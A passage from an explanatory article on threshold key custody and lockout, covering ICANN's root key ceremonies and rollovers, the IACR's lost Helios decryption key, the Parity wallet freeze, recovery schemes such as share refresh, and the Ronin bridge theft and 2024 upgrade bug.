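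The emergency arrangements lasted well beyond one ceremony. In February 2021 seven local staff held another at El Segundo along the same lines, according to the plan in Pavez (2020), *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*. ICANN returned to Culpeper in May 2022, still with minimal attendance, and reissued the officers' credentials (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 45*, 2022). In August ICANN (2022) announced a "partial resumption" of face-to-face ceremonies. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, date the return to normal in-person ceremonies to 2022. But IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 47* (2022) still lists reduced attendance that November, two and a half years after the first emergency ceremony.

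The restrictions also delayed the replacement of officers. ICANN told Ondřej Filip in February 2020 that he would take over from a departing officer at the April ceremony, but he did not take up the role until May 2022. If the pandemic had made several serving officers permanently unavailable, ICANN could not have replaced them in the usual way, because an officer takes over a deposit box in person.

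### Signing ahead

A lockout of the root key harms nobody until Verisign runs out of valid signed lists. Each ceremony prepares the lists for the following quarter while Verisign is still publishing those for the current one, so ICANN always has some time to repair a lock or find more people. The table shows how much time it had in 2020. Verisign needed new lists on the first day of each quarter, but the last of the old ones would have stayed valid for about ten more days.

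| | February 2020 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned ceremony | 12 February | 23 April |
| New lists needed | 1 April | 1 July |
| Margin | 7 weeks | Almost 10 weeks |
| Last old list expires | About 11 April | About 11 July |
| Margin until then | About 8 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Actual delay | 3 days | None |

The jammed safe used up less than half a week of a seven-week margin. IANA does not class such an event as a disruption under its disaster recovery procedure, which excludes any delay that staff can overcome in time by repairing equipment or rescheduling.

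A ten-week stock of signed lists would have been too short for the pandemic, so at the April ceremony ICANN signed the lists for three quarters, through March 2021, instead of one. The signing logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) show that the three runs started at 18:42, 18:50 and 18:54 UTC, so the third began 12 minutes after the first. ICANN then had lists for the next 49 weeks. Without the extra signatures, it would have needed another ceremony that summer.

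ICANN kept the additional lists in its own custody and released them a quarter at a time. It gave Verisign the last set on 16 November 2020 (Pavez, 2020, *SKR 2021-Q1 Transmitted to Verisign*). The February 2021 ceremony signed lists for three more quarters. Together, the two ceremonies covered 18 months, which would normally take six ceremonies.

This works because ICANN and Verisign know months ahead which keys the lists must contain. Nobody can sign a decision that far ahead if it depends on later events. Signing further ahead also weakens the officers' control, in this case over lists that Verisign would publish as late as the following March. Davies said the choice of nine months balanced the danger of missing a ceremony against the danger of holding signatures for so long. Because ICANN kept the unreleased lists, it could at least withhold them if one of Verisign's keys leaked.

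ICANN also signs alternative lists in case it has to postpone or reverse a key change, and the logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) show that it was already doing so in February 2025. In a later consultation, critics argued that someone might publish an old list after ICANN had switched to another, and one called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports that its security advisers supported keeping the alternatives. ICANN noted the objection but did not change its plan.

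### Replacing the root key

Signed lists give ICANN time to regain access to the root key, but they cannot make up for its permanent loss. If any other zone loses its key, the operator can replace it by asking the zone above to publish the new key's fingerprint. The root has no zone above it, so every resolver that checks signatures must obtain the new public key for itself.

Many resolvers can add a new root key to the keys they trust automatically, under an internet standard called RFC 5011. ICANN adds the new key to the published list and signs the list with the old key. If the new key stays on the list for 30 days with valid signatures, the resolver starts trusting it. Other resolvers need an administrator to edit a file or the manufacturer to supply a software update. ICANN expects those changes to take months or years.

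The automatic method works only while ICANN can still sign with the old key. If that key were lost, the key lists already signed would not help, because adding a new key to them would invalidate their signatures. ICANN could start signing with a new root key long before the world's resolvers could accept those signatures.

ICANN has replaced the root key twice, both times while the old key still worked. It planned the first change for October 2017. Shortly before, resolvers had begun signaling which root keys they trusted. Some reported keys that ICANN had never used for the root. Others appeared to have the new key at one time and only the old one at another, possibly because several machines shared an address. Wessels and Arends report that ICANN postponed the change for a year to investigate. The delay also gave ICANN and Verisign time to contact software developers who had not added the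 new key to their products, and operators who were apparently not using it.

ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2018 with few disruptions, but some machines behaved unexpectedly. Daily requests to the root servers for DNSSEC data rose from 15 million that October to 1.15 billion in March 2019, according to Verisign figures reported by Kevin Murphy of the trade site Domain Incite. The servers handled the extra traffic. In 2026, seven years after ICANN revoked the original key, about 3.5% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust still had it.

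ICANN then proposed to replace the key every three years, but the next change took eight. The pandemic disrupted the schedule. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but had to abandon it, because the HSMs had reached the end of their manufacturer's support and the key would have outlived them. It moved to a different make of HSM and generated another key, KSK-2024. ICANN first published the public half in January 2025, and about 500 days later, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had accepted it.

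KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. One administrator reported that mail servers running Zimbra on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so email had piled up. The owner of an ASUS router whose firmware contained only the old key found that lookups failed whenever signature checking was on. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, which collected both reports, found no sign of a major outage. Resolvers could keep the old list of keys for up to two days, so some faults may have appeared late.

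These machines still lacked a key that ICANN had been publishing for 21 months. The old key remains on the list, but ICANN no longer uses it to sign the list and plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027.

The next key change will also replace RSA signatures with ECDSA, a newer method that produces shorter signatures. ICANN plans to generate the new key in 2027, publish it beside the RSA key for about two years, and retire the RSA key in 2029. Its security advisers asked why the overlap should last two years when the automatic update method needs 30 days, and suggested ending it once resolvers' signals reached a set level. ICANN replied that many resolvers do not update automatically and that the signals are too unreliable to set the date. During the earlier revocation, the signals had shown use of the old key falling, but queries later slowly rose again.

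A long overlap reduces security. Publishing both kinds of signature makes DNS replies larger, and many would exceed the size limit that ICANN wants to keep. ICANN therefore plans to shorten Verisign's RSA zone-signing key from 2048 to 1536 bits for about three years. Critics estimate that this removes 16 to 22 bits of effective strength, so an attack would take about 65,000 to 4 million times less work. ICANN accepted that the shorter key is weaker, but argued in May 2026 that attackers would have only about 110 days to break each one, too little time with the capabilities then available.

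ICANN could prepare for a sudden loss by keeping a standby key that resolvers already trust. Davies raised this possibility after the events of 2020 and noted that a failure affecting the key in use must not also affect the standby. A standby stored in the safe that jammed in February 2020 would also have been inaccessible. Storing it elsewhere would avoid this but would give ICANN another site to protect, and anyone who stole the standby could forge records as easily as with the main key.

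KSK-2024 could have served as a partial standby from early 2025, once most resolvers trusted both it and the older key. When ICANN revokes the older key in January 2027, up-to-date resolvers will again have only one usable root key until they trust the ECDSA key too.

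## Keys lost beyond recovery

The 2020 lockout was recoverable because the root key was intact behind the jammed safe door and ICANN could pay a locksmith to reach it. A lockout is permanent if nobody has the power to act without the keys and either too few survive to meet the threshold or the program that checks them no longer works. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) permanently lost the result of an election in 2025, but it could hold another one. Owners of cryptocurrency wallets made by Parity had no similar remedy when their money froze in 2017.

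### An election nobody could count

The IACR, a scholarly society for cryptographers, opened online voting on 17 October 2025 to fill seven posts. It used Helios, a system that encrypts each vote in the voter's browser. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and Helios needed all three of their private keys to decrypt the result. After voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key.

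Helios adds up the votes while they are still encrypted, and the trustees decrypt only the total. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) gives a small example modulo 23, in which the combined votes are the pair (16, 17) and the private key is 6. Raising 16 to the power 6 gives 4. Dividing 17 by 4 gives 10 (since 4 × 10 = 40 = 17 + 23), and 10 is 5³, so the total is 3. Three trustees can share this step as the three holders of an RSA key do. If their shares of the key are 1, 2 and 3, they publish 16, 3 and 2, whose product is again 4. If one of these results is missing, the other two do not give the total. An outsider could solve an example this small by trying every key, but a real election uses numbers far too large for that.

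The IACR's announcement said the three had acted as trustees "in accordance with the bylaws" (reposted to a mailing list in Gutmann, *When your security is too secure*, 2025), but the bylaws have no rule about keys and so did not require all three. They do require the election committee to have at least three members and at least two independent people to verify the count (IACR, *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research*, 2025).

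The 3-of-3 rule came from the IACR's choice of trustees and software. When the society was considering Helios, Haber, Benaloh and Halevi planned for every committee member to be a trustee (*The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*, 2010). They thought outsiders were unlikely to put much effort into interfering with the society's elections. They worried more about insiders, because the officers controlled the society's server and were likely to stand for the board.

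Helios needs every trustee's key because it combines keys that the trustees generate separately. Benaloh and colleagues point out that this takes only about a dozen lines of code, which a knowledgeable trustee can check on the spot. Generating m-of-n keys takes several rounds of secret messages and a much longer program. Modified versions of Helios can generate m-of-n keys, but the version the IACR used could not, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

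The IACR had used Helios every year since 2010. If it had three trustees each time and lost no other key, it lost one key in 48, or about 2%. At a 2% loss rate, lost keys would stop about one election in 17 under a 3-of-3 rule and about one in 840 under a 2-of-3 rule. A single loss is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggests that this could happen within 16 years without the IACR being unusually careless.

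The society voided the vote and started again on 21 November with the same candidates and electoral roll. It adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla took over.

The IACR's new rule lets any two trustees decrypt individual votes, which previously took all three. They still cannot fake the result, because anyone can check a Helios count against the published encrypted votes. A reader responding to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) suggested a better rule, with five trustees and any three needed to decrypt. Two trustees would then be unable to read the votes, and the society could lose two keys and still decrypt the result. The bylaws already allowed a committee of five.

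Because of the lost key, a month of voting was wasted and IACR members had to vote again. Nobody will ever know whether the second vote changed the outcome. A second failure could have been more serious. The new vote was due to close on 20 December and the bylaws require at least 30 days for voting, so the society could not have held a third vote before terms of office ended with the calendar year.

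### The Parity freeze

Parity Technologies wrote software for Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether. OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* explains that each Parity multisig wallet was a very short program that passed requests to a single shared program, called a library. The library contained the instructions for checking signatures and paying out money.

Parity had adapted the library from the code of an ordinary wallet and left in two functions, one that named the wallet's owner and one that let the owner delete the program. Parity had never named an owner for the library itself. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 used the first function to become its owner and the second to delete it. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* reports that the wallets that relied on the library could no longer pay anyone.

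In a report quoted by Sophos, Parity counted 587 affected wallets containing 513,774.16 ether, worth about $170 million at that week's price of $330.50 per ether. More than half belonged to the Web3 Foundation, which was funding Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder, Gavin Wood. O'Leary (2017) put Polkadot's share at $98 million.

The affected wallets were all created after 20 July 2017, when Parity released new code in response to an earlier theft. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* reports that Parity had known of the weakness for three months. Someone had recommended naming an owner for the library, but Parity left the change for a later routine update, according to Finance Magnates.

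Every wallet still had all its keys and a full set of willing key holders. But without the library, the wallets could not count signatures, so a 1-of-5 wallet was locked just as a 5-of-5 wallet was. The formula for lockout, n − m + 1 lost keys, does not account for losing the code that counts signatures. The wallets could still receive ether because they contained their own deposit code, so anyone who paid into one after the freeze lost that money too.

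The owners could not switch to a new library, because each wallet's code permanently fixed the address of the old one. Releasing the money would have required a hard fork, in which the people who run Ethereum's computers adopt new rules for the whole network. Two Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs) offered ways to do this. EIP-156, which predated the freeze, would have let people reclaim ether from several kinds of stuck account. EIP-999 would have put a working library back at the old address.

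Opponents objected to rewriting the ledger's rules to repair one company's mistake. In April 2018 an informal vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, went against EIP-999. Ethereum has adopted neither proposal, and the ether is still frozen.

### Three ways out of a lockout

The IACR's remedy was to repeat the decision. This works if the people who made the decision can make it again in time and someone has the authority to cancel the first attempt. It does not recover anything that was locked up. The wallet owners could agree again to make a payment, but they could not make it without the frozen ether.

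A group that still has a quorum can replace a lost key before losing another. If the owners of a 2-of-3 wallet lose one key, they can use the other two to send all the money to a new wallet with three new keys. Until they do, losing either remaining key would lock them out. The IACR could not do this, because under a 3-of-3 rule the first loss leaves no quorum. Parity's customers still had their quorums, but their wallets could not move money without the destroyed library.

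The remaining remedy is to appeal to someone with authority over the scheme. ICANN can have its own safes drilled open. The IACR's bylaws let it return to paper ballots at any time without asking the members, so a failure of Helios can never stop its elections. But such authority also creates a way around the threshold, because if one director can order a safe opened, a thief may need to deceive only that director.

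A blockchain usually has no such authority. No owner or court can order the network to pay out from a wallet without the required signatures, which prevents both seizure and rescue of the money. Ethereum made an exception in 2016, when a hard fork returned money stolen from an investment fund called The DAO. The network split in two because some operators rejected the change and kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. The wallet owners needed the same kind of agreement a year later and did not get it.

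### Preparing for a lost key

The holders of a split key can replace a lost share without changing the key or reassembling it. In the earlier example, the line y = 7 + 3x hid the key 7, and three holders had the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Suppose the third holder loses their share. In a step called a share refresh, the other two choose a random line that passes through zero, say y = 4x, and add its heights to their own. Their new shares are (1, 14) and (2, 21), which lie on the line y = 7 + 7x, so the key is still 7.

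The two holders can now make a share for a newcomer at x = 4. On any straight line, the height at 4 is three times the height at 2 minus twice the height at 1, which here is 63 − 28 = 35. To avoid revealing their own shares, the two agree on a random number, say 50. The holder at 2 sends the newcomer 63 + 50 = 113, the holder at 1 sends −28 − 50 = −78, and the newcomer adds them to get 35.

The lost share, (3, 16), is useless with the new shares, but a thief who found it and a forgotten copy of (1, 10) could still work out the key. The holders therefore have to destroy their old shares, but it is hard to prove that someone has deleted a file. Benaloh and colleagues propose having secure hardware hold the shares and certify each deletion. A thief might also pose as a holder who has lost a share and ask for a new one, so the remaining holders need a reliable way to check who is asking.

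A spare key is one that the group does not normally use. It must be on the list of accepted keys before anything goes wrong. Suppose a group with a 3-of-5 rule adds a sixth key and still requires three signatures. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of lockout falls from 0.12% to 0.009%, while the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to 0.22%. The risk of theft may be higher still, because a group may take months to notice that a key it never uses is missing. Regular checks, like the yearly ones ICANN makes on its recovery shares, shorten that time.

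Copying an existing key is simpler. In an earlier Helios election at the Belgian university UCLouvain, trustees saved their private keys on several USB sticks. Benaloh and colleagues note that people tend to blame the organizer when a trustee loses a key, which gives the organizer a reason to keep copies of every key. In Franklin County, Idaho, officials used an m-of-n system for a 2022 election but also copied the trustees' keys onto thumb drives. They kept the drives in the election administrator's safes, together with the trustees' own devices. Anyone who could open the safes and read the drives could use the keys without the trustees.

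A recovery path based on inactivity relaxes the signing rule after a long period without use. For example, a wallet might normally require three of five keys but accept a single recovery key if nobody has made a payment for a year. The program records the date of the last payment, and each new payment restarts the one-year wait. If the owners lose three keys, they wait out the year and then use the recovery key.

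A thief who steals the recovery key also has to wait a year, and the owners can keep the thief out by making a small payment every few months, which restarts the waiting period. If they lose their quorum, they can no longer do this, and after a year either the thief or the rightful holder of the recovery key can take the money, whichever acts first. The waiting period also has to be longer than any innocent interruption. ICANN held no ceremonies at Culpeper between April 2020 and May 2022, so a one-year limit there would have expired while the officers were well and still had their keys.

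All of these measures depend on the program that applies the rules. If Parity had put spare keys and a recovery path in its library, devops199 would have deleted them along with the rest of the library's code.

### Lockout on purpose

The calculations so far cover only accidental lockout, but n − m + 1 key holders can also cause a lockout deliberately by refusing to sign. Under a 100-of-150 rule, 51 holders are enough. They cannot take the money, but they can stop everyone else from using it and demand something in return for signing. They can bargain this way because, unlike people who have lost their keys, they can end the lockout whenever they choose.

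In some signing methods, even fewer than n − m + 1 holders can cause long delays, because the software picks m holders for each attempt and has to start again with a different selection if one of them does not answer. In April 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, whose funds are held by validators who sign jointly. Trail of Bits' *Chainflip* (2023) lists 26 issues, including "A malicious minority can ruin liveness", which it rates as medium severity.

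A group can discourage holders from refusing to sign by punishing or expelling those who fail to sign. It then has to distinguish refusal from a broken computer or a lost key, which can look the same from outside. If it relies on reports from other holders, dishonest holders can accuse honest ones. Each expulsion also leaves fewer keys, so unless the group replaces them, it takes fewer refusals to block the next signature.

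Deliberate refusal is especially dangerous when a wallet has a recovery path based on inactivity. In the 3-of-5 wallet with a one-year limit, three holders who refuse to sign also keep the clock from restarting. If one of them has the recovery key, that person can take all the money after a year without either honest holder's signature.

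## The Ronin bridge theft: one company with five of nine keys

The IACR and the owners of Parity wallets could not carry out actions they wanted. The Ronin bridge failed in the opposite way in March 2022, when it paid out about $620 million that no legitimate quorum had meant to release. No key was missing, and the program correctly counted five genuine signatures. An intruder had obtained four of them from one company's machines and the fifth through a permission the company had stopped needing about three months earlier.

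### The bridge and its nine validators

Sky Mavis, a Vietnamese company, makes Axie Infinity, a game in which players buy, breed and battle digital creatures. The game first ran on Ethereum, which charges a fee for every transaction. According to Ronin Network's documentation, high fees and congestion periodically halted the game's economy. Sky Mavis built a separate blockchain called Ronin and opened it in February 2021.

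Players used the Ronin bridge to move money between Ethereum and Ronin. When they deposited ether on Ethereum, the bridge gave them claims to it on Ronin. *The Axie Infinity hack, what happened, and why people keep talking* (White, 2022) compares these claims to casino chips, which are worth their face value only while the cashier has the money to redeem them. More than half of the players lived in the Philippines in November 2021, and some of them played for a living.

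Ronin was fast and cheap because a few known organizations ran it, whereas thousands of independent computers run Ethereum. These organizations, called validators, approved each new block of transactions and signed withdrawals from the bridge. Signatures from any five of the nine validators could release money. Sky Mavis chose five because some validators' computers fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck while catching up, according to Ronin Network's *Community Alert* (2022), the company's first account of the theft. The bridge could therefore keep paying withdrawals with four validators unavailable.

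On paper, the five-of-nine rule was the balanced one that Shamir recommended for nine keys. But Ronin's rule for approving blocks was stricter. BitPinas' *Axie Infinity Names Ubisoft, Binance as Initial Validator for Ronin Sidechain* (2020) gives it as two thirds of the validators, or six out of nine. If that rule still applied in 2022, withdrawing all the bridge's funds required one fewer validator than recording a move in the game.

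Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Axie DAO, a community organization with its own treasury, ran another. Sky Mavis did not name the operators of the remaining four in its accounts of the theft. In December 2020 it had announced five outside validators: Binance, Ubisoft, Animoca Brands, Nonfungible.com and Sparq. Animoca was listed as a new validator in April 2022, so it was probably not one of the nine at the time of the theft. The other four companies may have run the four unidentified validators, since the number matches, but that is only a guess.

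### How the intruder got five signatures

In November 2021 Ronin had more users than it could handle, and Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions to players. *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis' post-mortem, says that Axie DAO put the company on an allowlist so that it could sign "various transactions" on the DAO's behalf. The two organizations ended the arrangement in December, but nobody removed the permission.

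The earlier alert describes the list in two ways. According to one passage, Axie DAO had approved Sky Mavis as a signer, and according to another, the list contained the network address of Axie DAO's validator. In both accounts, a request sent through the Sky Mavis server that handled free transactions could still obtain Axie DAO's signature.

Sky Mavis employees constantly received spear-phishing messages, which are tailored to a particular person to trick them into giving an attacker access. One employee fell for one, and the intruder used that person's access to get into the company's systems and then its four validators. By the company's own account, four signatures were not enough to forge a withdrawal. The intruder then found the server for free transactions and used it to get the fifth signature.

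Although the alert lists Axie DAO's private key among five that were "hacked", the method it describes did not require a copy of that key. Axie DAO still held the key, but anyone who controlled the Sky Mavis server could obtain signatures made with it, so stronger protection against copying would have made no difference.

On 23 March 2022 the intruder withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, in two transactions. Estimates of the total value range from $614 million to $625 million, depending on the ether price used.

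Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days, although anyone could see both withdrawals on Ethereum's public ledger. It found out on 29 March, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, worth about $17 million. The company later admitted it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The bridge stayed open until the user's report, so people could keep buying claims it could not redeem. White found it hard to believe that a company could miss such a sum for so long, but thought it would be no better if Sky Mavis had known and kept quiet.

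### The thieves and the repayment

On 14 April the FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers associated with the North Korean government, in a statement quoted by UPI (2022). The US Treasury linked Lazarus to the Ethereum address that had received the money and added the address to its sanctions list (Daniel, 2022, *Now we know who’s behind one of the largest crypto heists*). The sanctions barred US companies from dealing with the address but could not recover the stolen ether. A week after the discovery, more than 170,000 ether was still publicly visible at the address, and the thieves had begun moving some of the rest through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from (Blockworks, *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*).

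Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors led by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and promised to repay users whether or not anyone recovered the stolen money. According to Ronin Network's *The Ronin Bridge Is Open*, 56,000 of the 173,600 stolen ether belonged to Axie DAO's treasury. Users had exchanged claims on another 46,000 through Binance while the bridge was closed, and the game's own funds and founding team supplied the ether. Sky Mavis covered the remaining 71,600 ether and all of the USDC.

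Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, bore about a third of the loss in ether. Its 56,000 ether was not repaid. Sky Mavis hoped that law enforcement would recover it, and if that did not happen within two years, Axie DAO's members were to vote on what to do.

The bridge reopened on 28 June, three months after Sky Mavis shut it. The theft therefore also caused a lockout, although Binance's exchange service eased it for some users.

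### Which change would have stopped the theft

*Community Alert* calls the small number of validators the "root cause". The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* blames poor governance and contrasts Ronin's five out of nine with Ethereum's 300,000 validators. But if nine separate organizations had each guarded one key, the intruder would have had to break into five of them. A network with 90 validators and a 50-of-90 rule would have been just as easy to rob if 50 of the validators were on one company's machines.

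The number of keys one company controlled and the permission nobody had revoked mattered more. Either alone would have left the intruder short of a quorum. The table assumes the intruder would have had the same access to Sky Mavis's systems and no other way into an outside validator.

| Change before the theft | Signatures the intruder could get | Signatures required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
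| Axie DAO's permission removed | 4 | 5 |
| One company key moved to an independent validator | 4 | 5 |
| Three company keys moved to independent validators | 2 | 5 |
| Threshold raised to six | 5 | 6 |
| Permission removed and three company keys moved | 1 | 5 |

Removing the permission was the easiest of these changes. It would have taken a few minutes in December 2021 and would have stopped this theft. But the intruder would still have had four signatures, and could have phished one person at any of the other five validators or waited for the next busy period, when Sky Mavis might again have asked for help.

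Moving three of the company's four keys to other organizations would have protected the bridge better. Even if everybody had forgotten about the permission, the intruder would have needed three more signatures from organizations with their own staff and machines. Sky Mavis would have lost some reliability, since it could keep its own validators up to date but had to rely on others to maintain theirs. The company later acknowledged, in a post quoted by Blockworks, that it had made "some trade-offs" while "racing for mainstream adoption".

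Axie DAO could also have kept the permission but narrowed it. Sky Mavis needed help with free transactions in a game, but the permission also let it obtain Axie DAO's signature on withdrawals from the bridge. If Axie DAO's validator had signed only game transactions at the company's request, the intruder would have had only four of the five required signatures.

An alarm alone would not have prevented the theft. The bridge paid as soon as it received five valid signatures, and the whole theft took only two payments. Someone who reacted to the first payment could, at best, have stopped the second. A faster warning would mainly have helped other people, by stopping new deposits and alerting exchanges before the thieves began to move the money.

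A timelock, which delays a payment after its approval, makes an alarm much more useful but does little without one. If Ronin had held each large withdrawal for seven days and nobody had checked the queue, the ether would have stayed in the bridge for that week. The user's withdrawal of 5,000 ether would presumably have gone through or joined the queue behind the thieves', and Sky Mavis would not have seen it fail, which was the only clue the company actually noticed.

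### What Sky Mavis repaired

Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight of nine on the day it discovered the theft. Five signatures could no longer authorize a withdrawal, but two absent validators could now block all withdrawals. If each validator is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, a 5-of-9 rule blocks withdrawals 0.09% of the time and an 8-of-9 rule 22.5% of the time. Sky Mavis had chosen the low threshold to avoid this problem. It could accept the stricter rule in March because it had already closed the bridge.

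Two days later the company replaced all four of its old validators, and in April it announced five new ones from outside the company: Delphi Digital, Animoca Brands, Dialectic, Nansen and Stable Node. It aimed for 21 validators within three months and more than 100 eventually, and had 11 by the end of April. The Block's *Sky Mavis’ Ronin sidechain expands to 17 validators to boost security* later reported three more additions, including Nansen, which Sky Mavis had expected to add within a week of announcing it.

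The new validators had their own staff and computers, so an intruder at Sky Mavis could no longer reach them all from one employee's account. They were less independent when it came to the company's wishes, because Animoca and Dialectic had both invested in the $150 million round that repaired Sky Mavis's finances and so had money at stake in the company's success.

When the bridge reopened in June 2022, it required more signatures for larger withdrawals. The table applies the percentages to the planned 21 validators, again on the assumption that each is unavailable 10% of the time.

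| Value of withdrawal | Share of validators | Signatures out of 21 | Chance of being blocked | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 70% | 15 | 0.3% | None |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% | 19 | 35% | None |
| $10 million or more | 90% | 19 | 35% | Human review over seven days |

The stricter rule usually only delayed a blocked withdrawal until enough validators were working again, but a thief would have needed four extra signatures for a large withdrawal. Ronin could therefore protect the payments that could ruin it while keeping the rest convenient.

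Ronin also capped total withdrawals at $50 million a day, excluding those that went to human review. Both 2022 withdrawals were well over $10 million and would have gone to a reviewer. A thief with enough signatures could have avoided review by making many smaller withdrawals, but the cap would then have limited the loss to about $300 million over the six days that Sky Mavis took to notice. An administrator could reset the cap if users reached it early in the day, so a thief who also controlled the administrator's account could have taken more.

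The new design added a second group of key holders, called governors, who could vote to add or remove validators, change the thresholds and replace the bridge's code. Ronin compared governors to a cold wallet, a cryptocurrency store that is kept offline and seldom used, and validators to a hot wallet, which is always connected. Ronin needed a way to correct mistakes and replace lost keys. But the governors' decisions could also change the effect of the validators' threshold, and in 2024 one did so by accident.

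### The upgrade that set the threshold to zero

By 6 August 2024, Ronin called the organizations that signed withdrawals "bridge operators", and each operator's signature had a weight. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that on that day bots withdrew cryptocurrency worth $11.8 million from the bridge without the operators' approval. Such bots search Ethereum for profitable transactions and try to make them before anyone else does.

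The program calculated the required weight as a percentage of the total weight of all operators. With 20 operators of weight 100, for example, the total would be 2,000, and a 70% rule would require 1,400, or 14 signatures. The upgrade made the program read the total from a new place in its memory, where nobody had stored a number. An empty place counts as zero, and 70% of zero is zero, so the program accepted withdrawals with no valid signatures.

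Ronin's developers said the same day that an upgrade, which had gone through the governance process, had caused the bridge to misinterpret the required vote threshold. *Ronin Bridge Security Analysis Audit* (2024), by the security firm Beosin, confirms the cause. The audit, which Ronin publishes with its documentation, found that the upgrade had set all the necessary values except the operators' weights. Halborn, also a security firm, found that the new code had two set-up functions and that the upgrade ran only the later one, skipping the one that would have stored the total.

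Beosin also tested the repair on a simulated bridge. The testers withdrew money using fake credentials while the weights were missing. They then passed a proposal that filled in the weights, and the same kind of withdrawal failed.

None of the repairs to custody could have helped. The program set the signing threshold as a percentage of the validators' total weight, which it read as zero, so it required no signatures however many validators there were and whether the percentage was 70 or 90. The three audits before the bridge reopened in 2022 could not have covered an upgrade written two years later. The fault was in the code that counted signatures, as at Parity, though there it locked everybody out instead of letting anybody withdraw funds. Checking that the total weight was above zero before any payment would have caused a lockout at Ronin too, but the governors could have ended it with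 the same repair.

The limits on large withdrawals probably reduced the loss. The ether taken was worth about $10 million, roughly the amount at which the 2022 rules called for human review. Beosin also describes a lock on large withdrawals that was still part of the design in 2024. The bridge held more than $850 million at the time, so the bots took about 1.4%. Unlike the signature rule, a limit on the amount can still work when the program is wrong about who has approved a payment.

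Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first suspicious withdrawal, compared with six days in 2022. The warning again came from outside, this time from white hats (hackers who look for flaws in order to get them fixed), who had also made the withdrawals. Ronin Network (2024) announced that the white hats had returned the ether and would receive a $500,000 reward, and that it expected the USDC later that day. It is hard to say how much a thief could have taken in those 40 minutes, but it would be about $50 million if the daily cap of 2022 still applied.

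The bridge stayed closed until the following month while outside firms audited it. Ronin decided to hand over operation of the bridge to a specialized provider, according to Coinspeaker's *Ronin Network Reopens Bridge after $10M Exploit in August*.

### Two temporary delegations

Axie DAO's permission resembles the emergency arrangement for the root key in April 2020, when four crypto officers sent their metal keys to ICANN employees. In both cases, an organization under pressure borrowed enough signing power to act without outsiders. ICANN started with none of the officers' keys and needed three, while Sky Mavis already had four of the five signatures the bridge required and needed only one more.

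ICANN announced its plan in advance. It says it consulted two public mailing lists, sent a general notice to about 700 subscribers, and published the board's decision. For the ceremony, IANA published the script, the logs, the audit footage and a Q&A about the changes. People could object to the plan before it took effect, and some did.

In its accounts of the theft, Sky Mavis does not mention any earlier announcement of its arrangement with Axie DAO. The operators of the other four validators had good reason to want one. With only four signatures, Sky Mavis needed at least one outside validator to approve each withdrawal. Once it also had Axie DAO's signature, a withdrawal could go through even if the other four all refused.

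ICANN limited its delegation to one ceremony, after which four employees were to arrange separately for couriers to return the keys, The Register reported. The emergency lasted more than two years, but the first approval did not carry over to the next ceremony. When ICANN wanted to hold that ceremony under similar conditions in February 2021, its board approved a new plan (Pavez).

Axie DAO's permission had no end date. It was needed for about a month, then stayed in place for roughly three more until the intruder used it. Somebody had to remember to remove it, but Axie DAO had little reason to think about it because it could still use its validator as before. An officer who lends a metal key, by contrast, cannot open the deposit box until the key comes back. If the permission had expired automatically at the end of December, Sky Mavis would have had to ask again.

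ICANN could not prove that its employees had given up all of their temporary access. In the mailing-list discussion that Davies had started in March 2020, one engineer worried that ICANN's staff would be left with a "big pile-o-keys" once the cameras were off, especially if they drilled the boxes and fitted new locks. Robert Kisteleki of RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, replied that nobody could prove the absence of later misuse and that the arrangement required some trust. Sending back the original keys meant that staff were not left with new ones, but an employee could still have copied a key before returning it.

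Axie DAO could have ended its delegation completely by deleting one allowlist entry, because each withdrawal needed a new signature. ICANN's delegation still had effects after the keys were returned, because the key lists signed in April 2020 ran through March 2021.

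## When separate keys are not independent

The Ronin bridge had a nominal threshold of five out of nine keys, but one company's systems could produce all five signatures. An auditor who counted keys in early 2022 would have found nine, and a program that checked their signatures correctly. To find the effective threshold, the auditor would also have had to ask who could make each key sign, and whether anyone could trigger the same payment without the keys.

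### A method for finding the effective threshold

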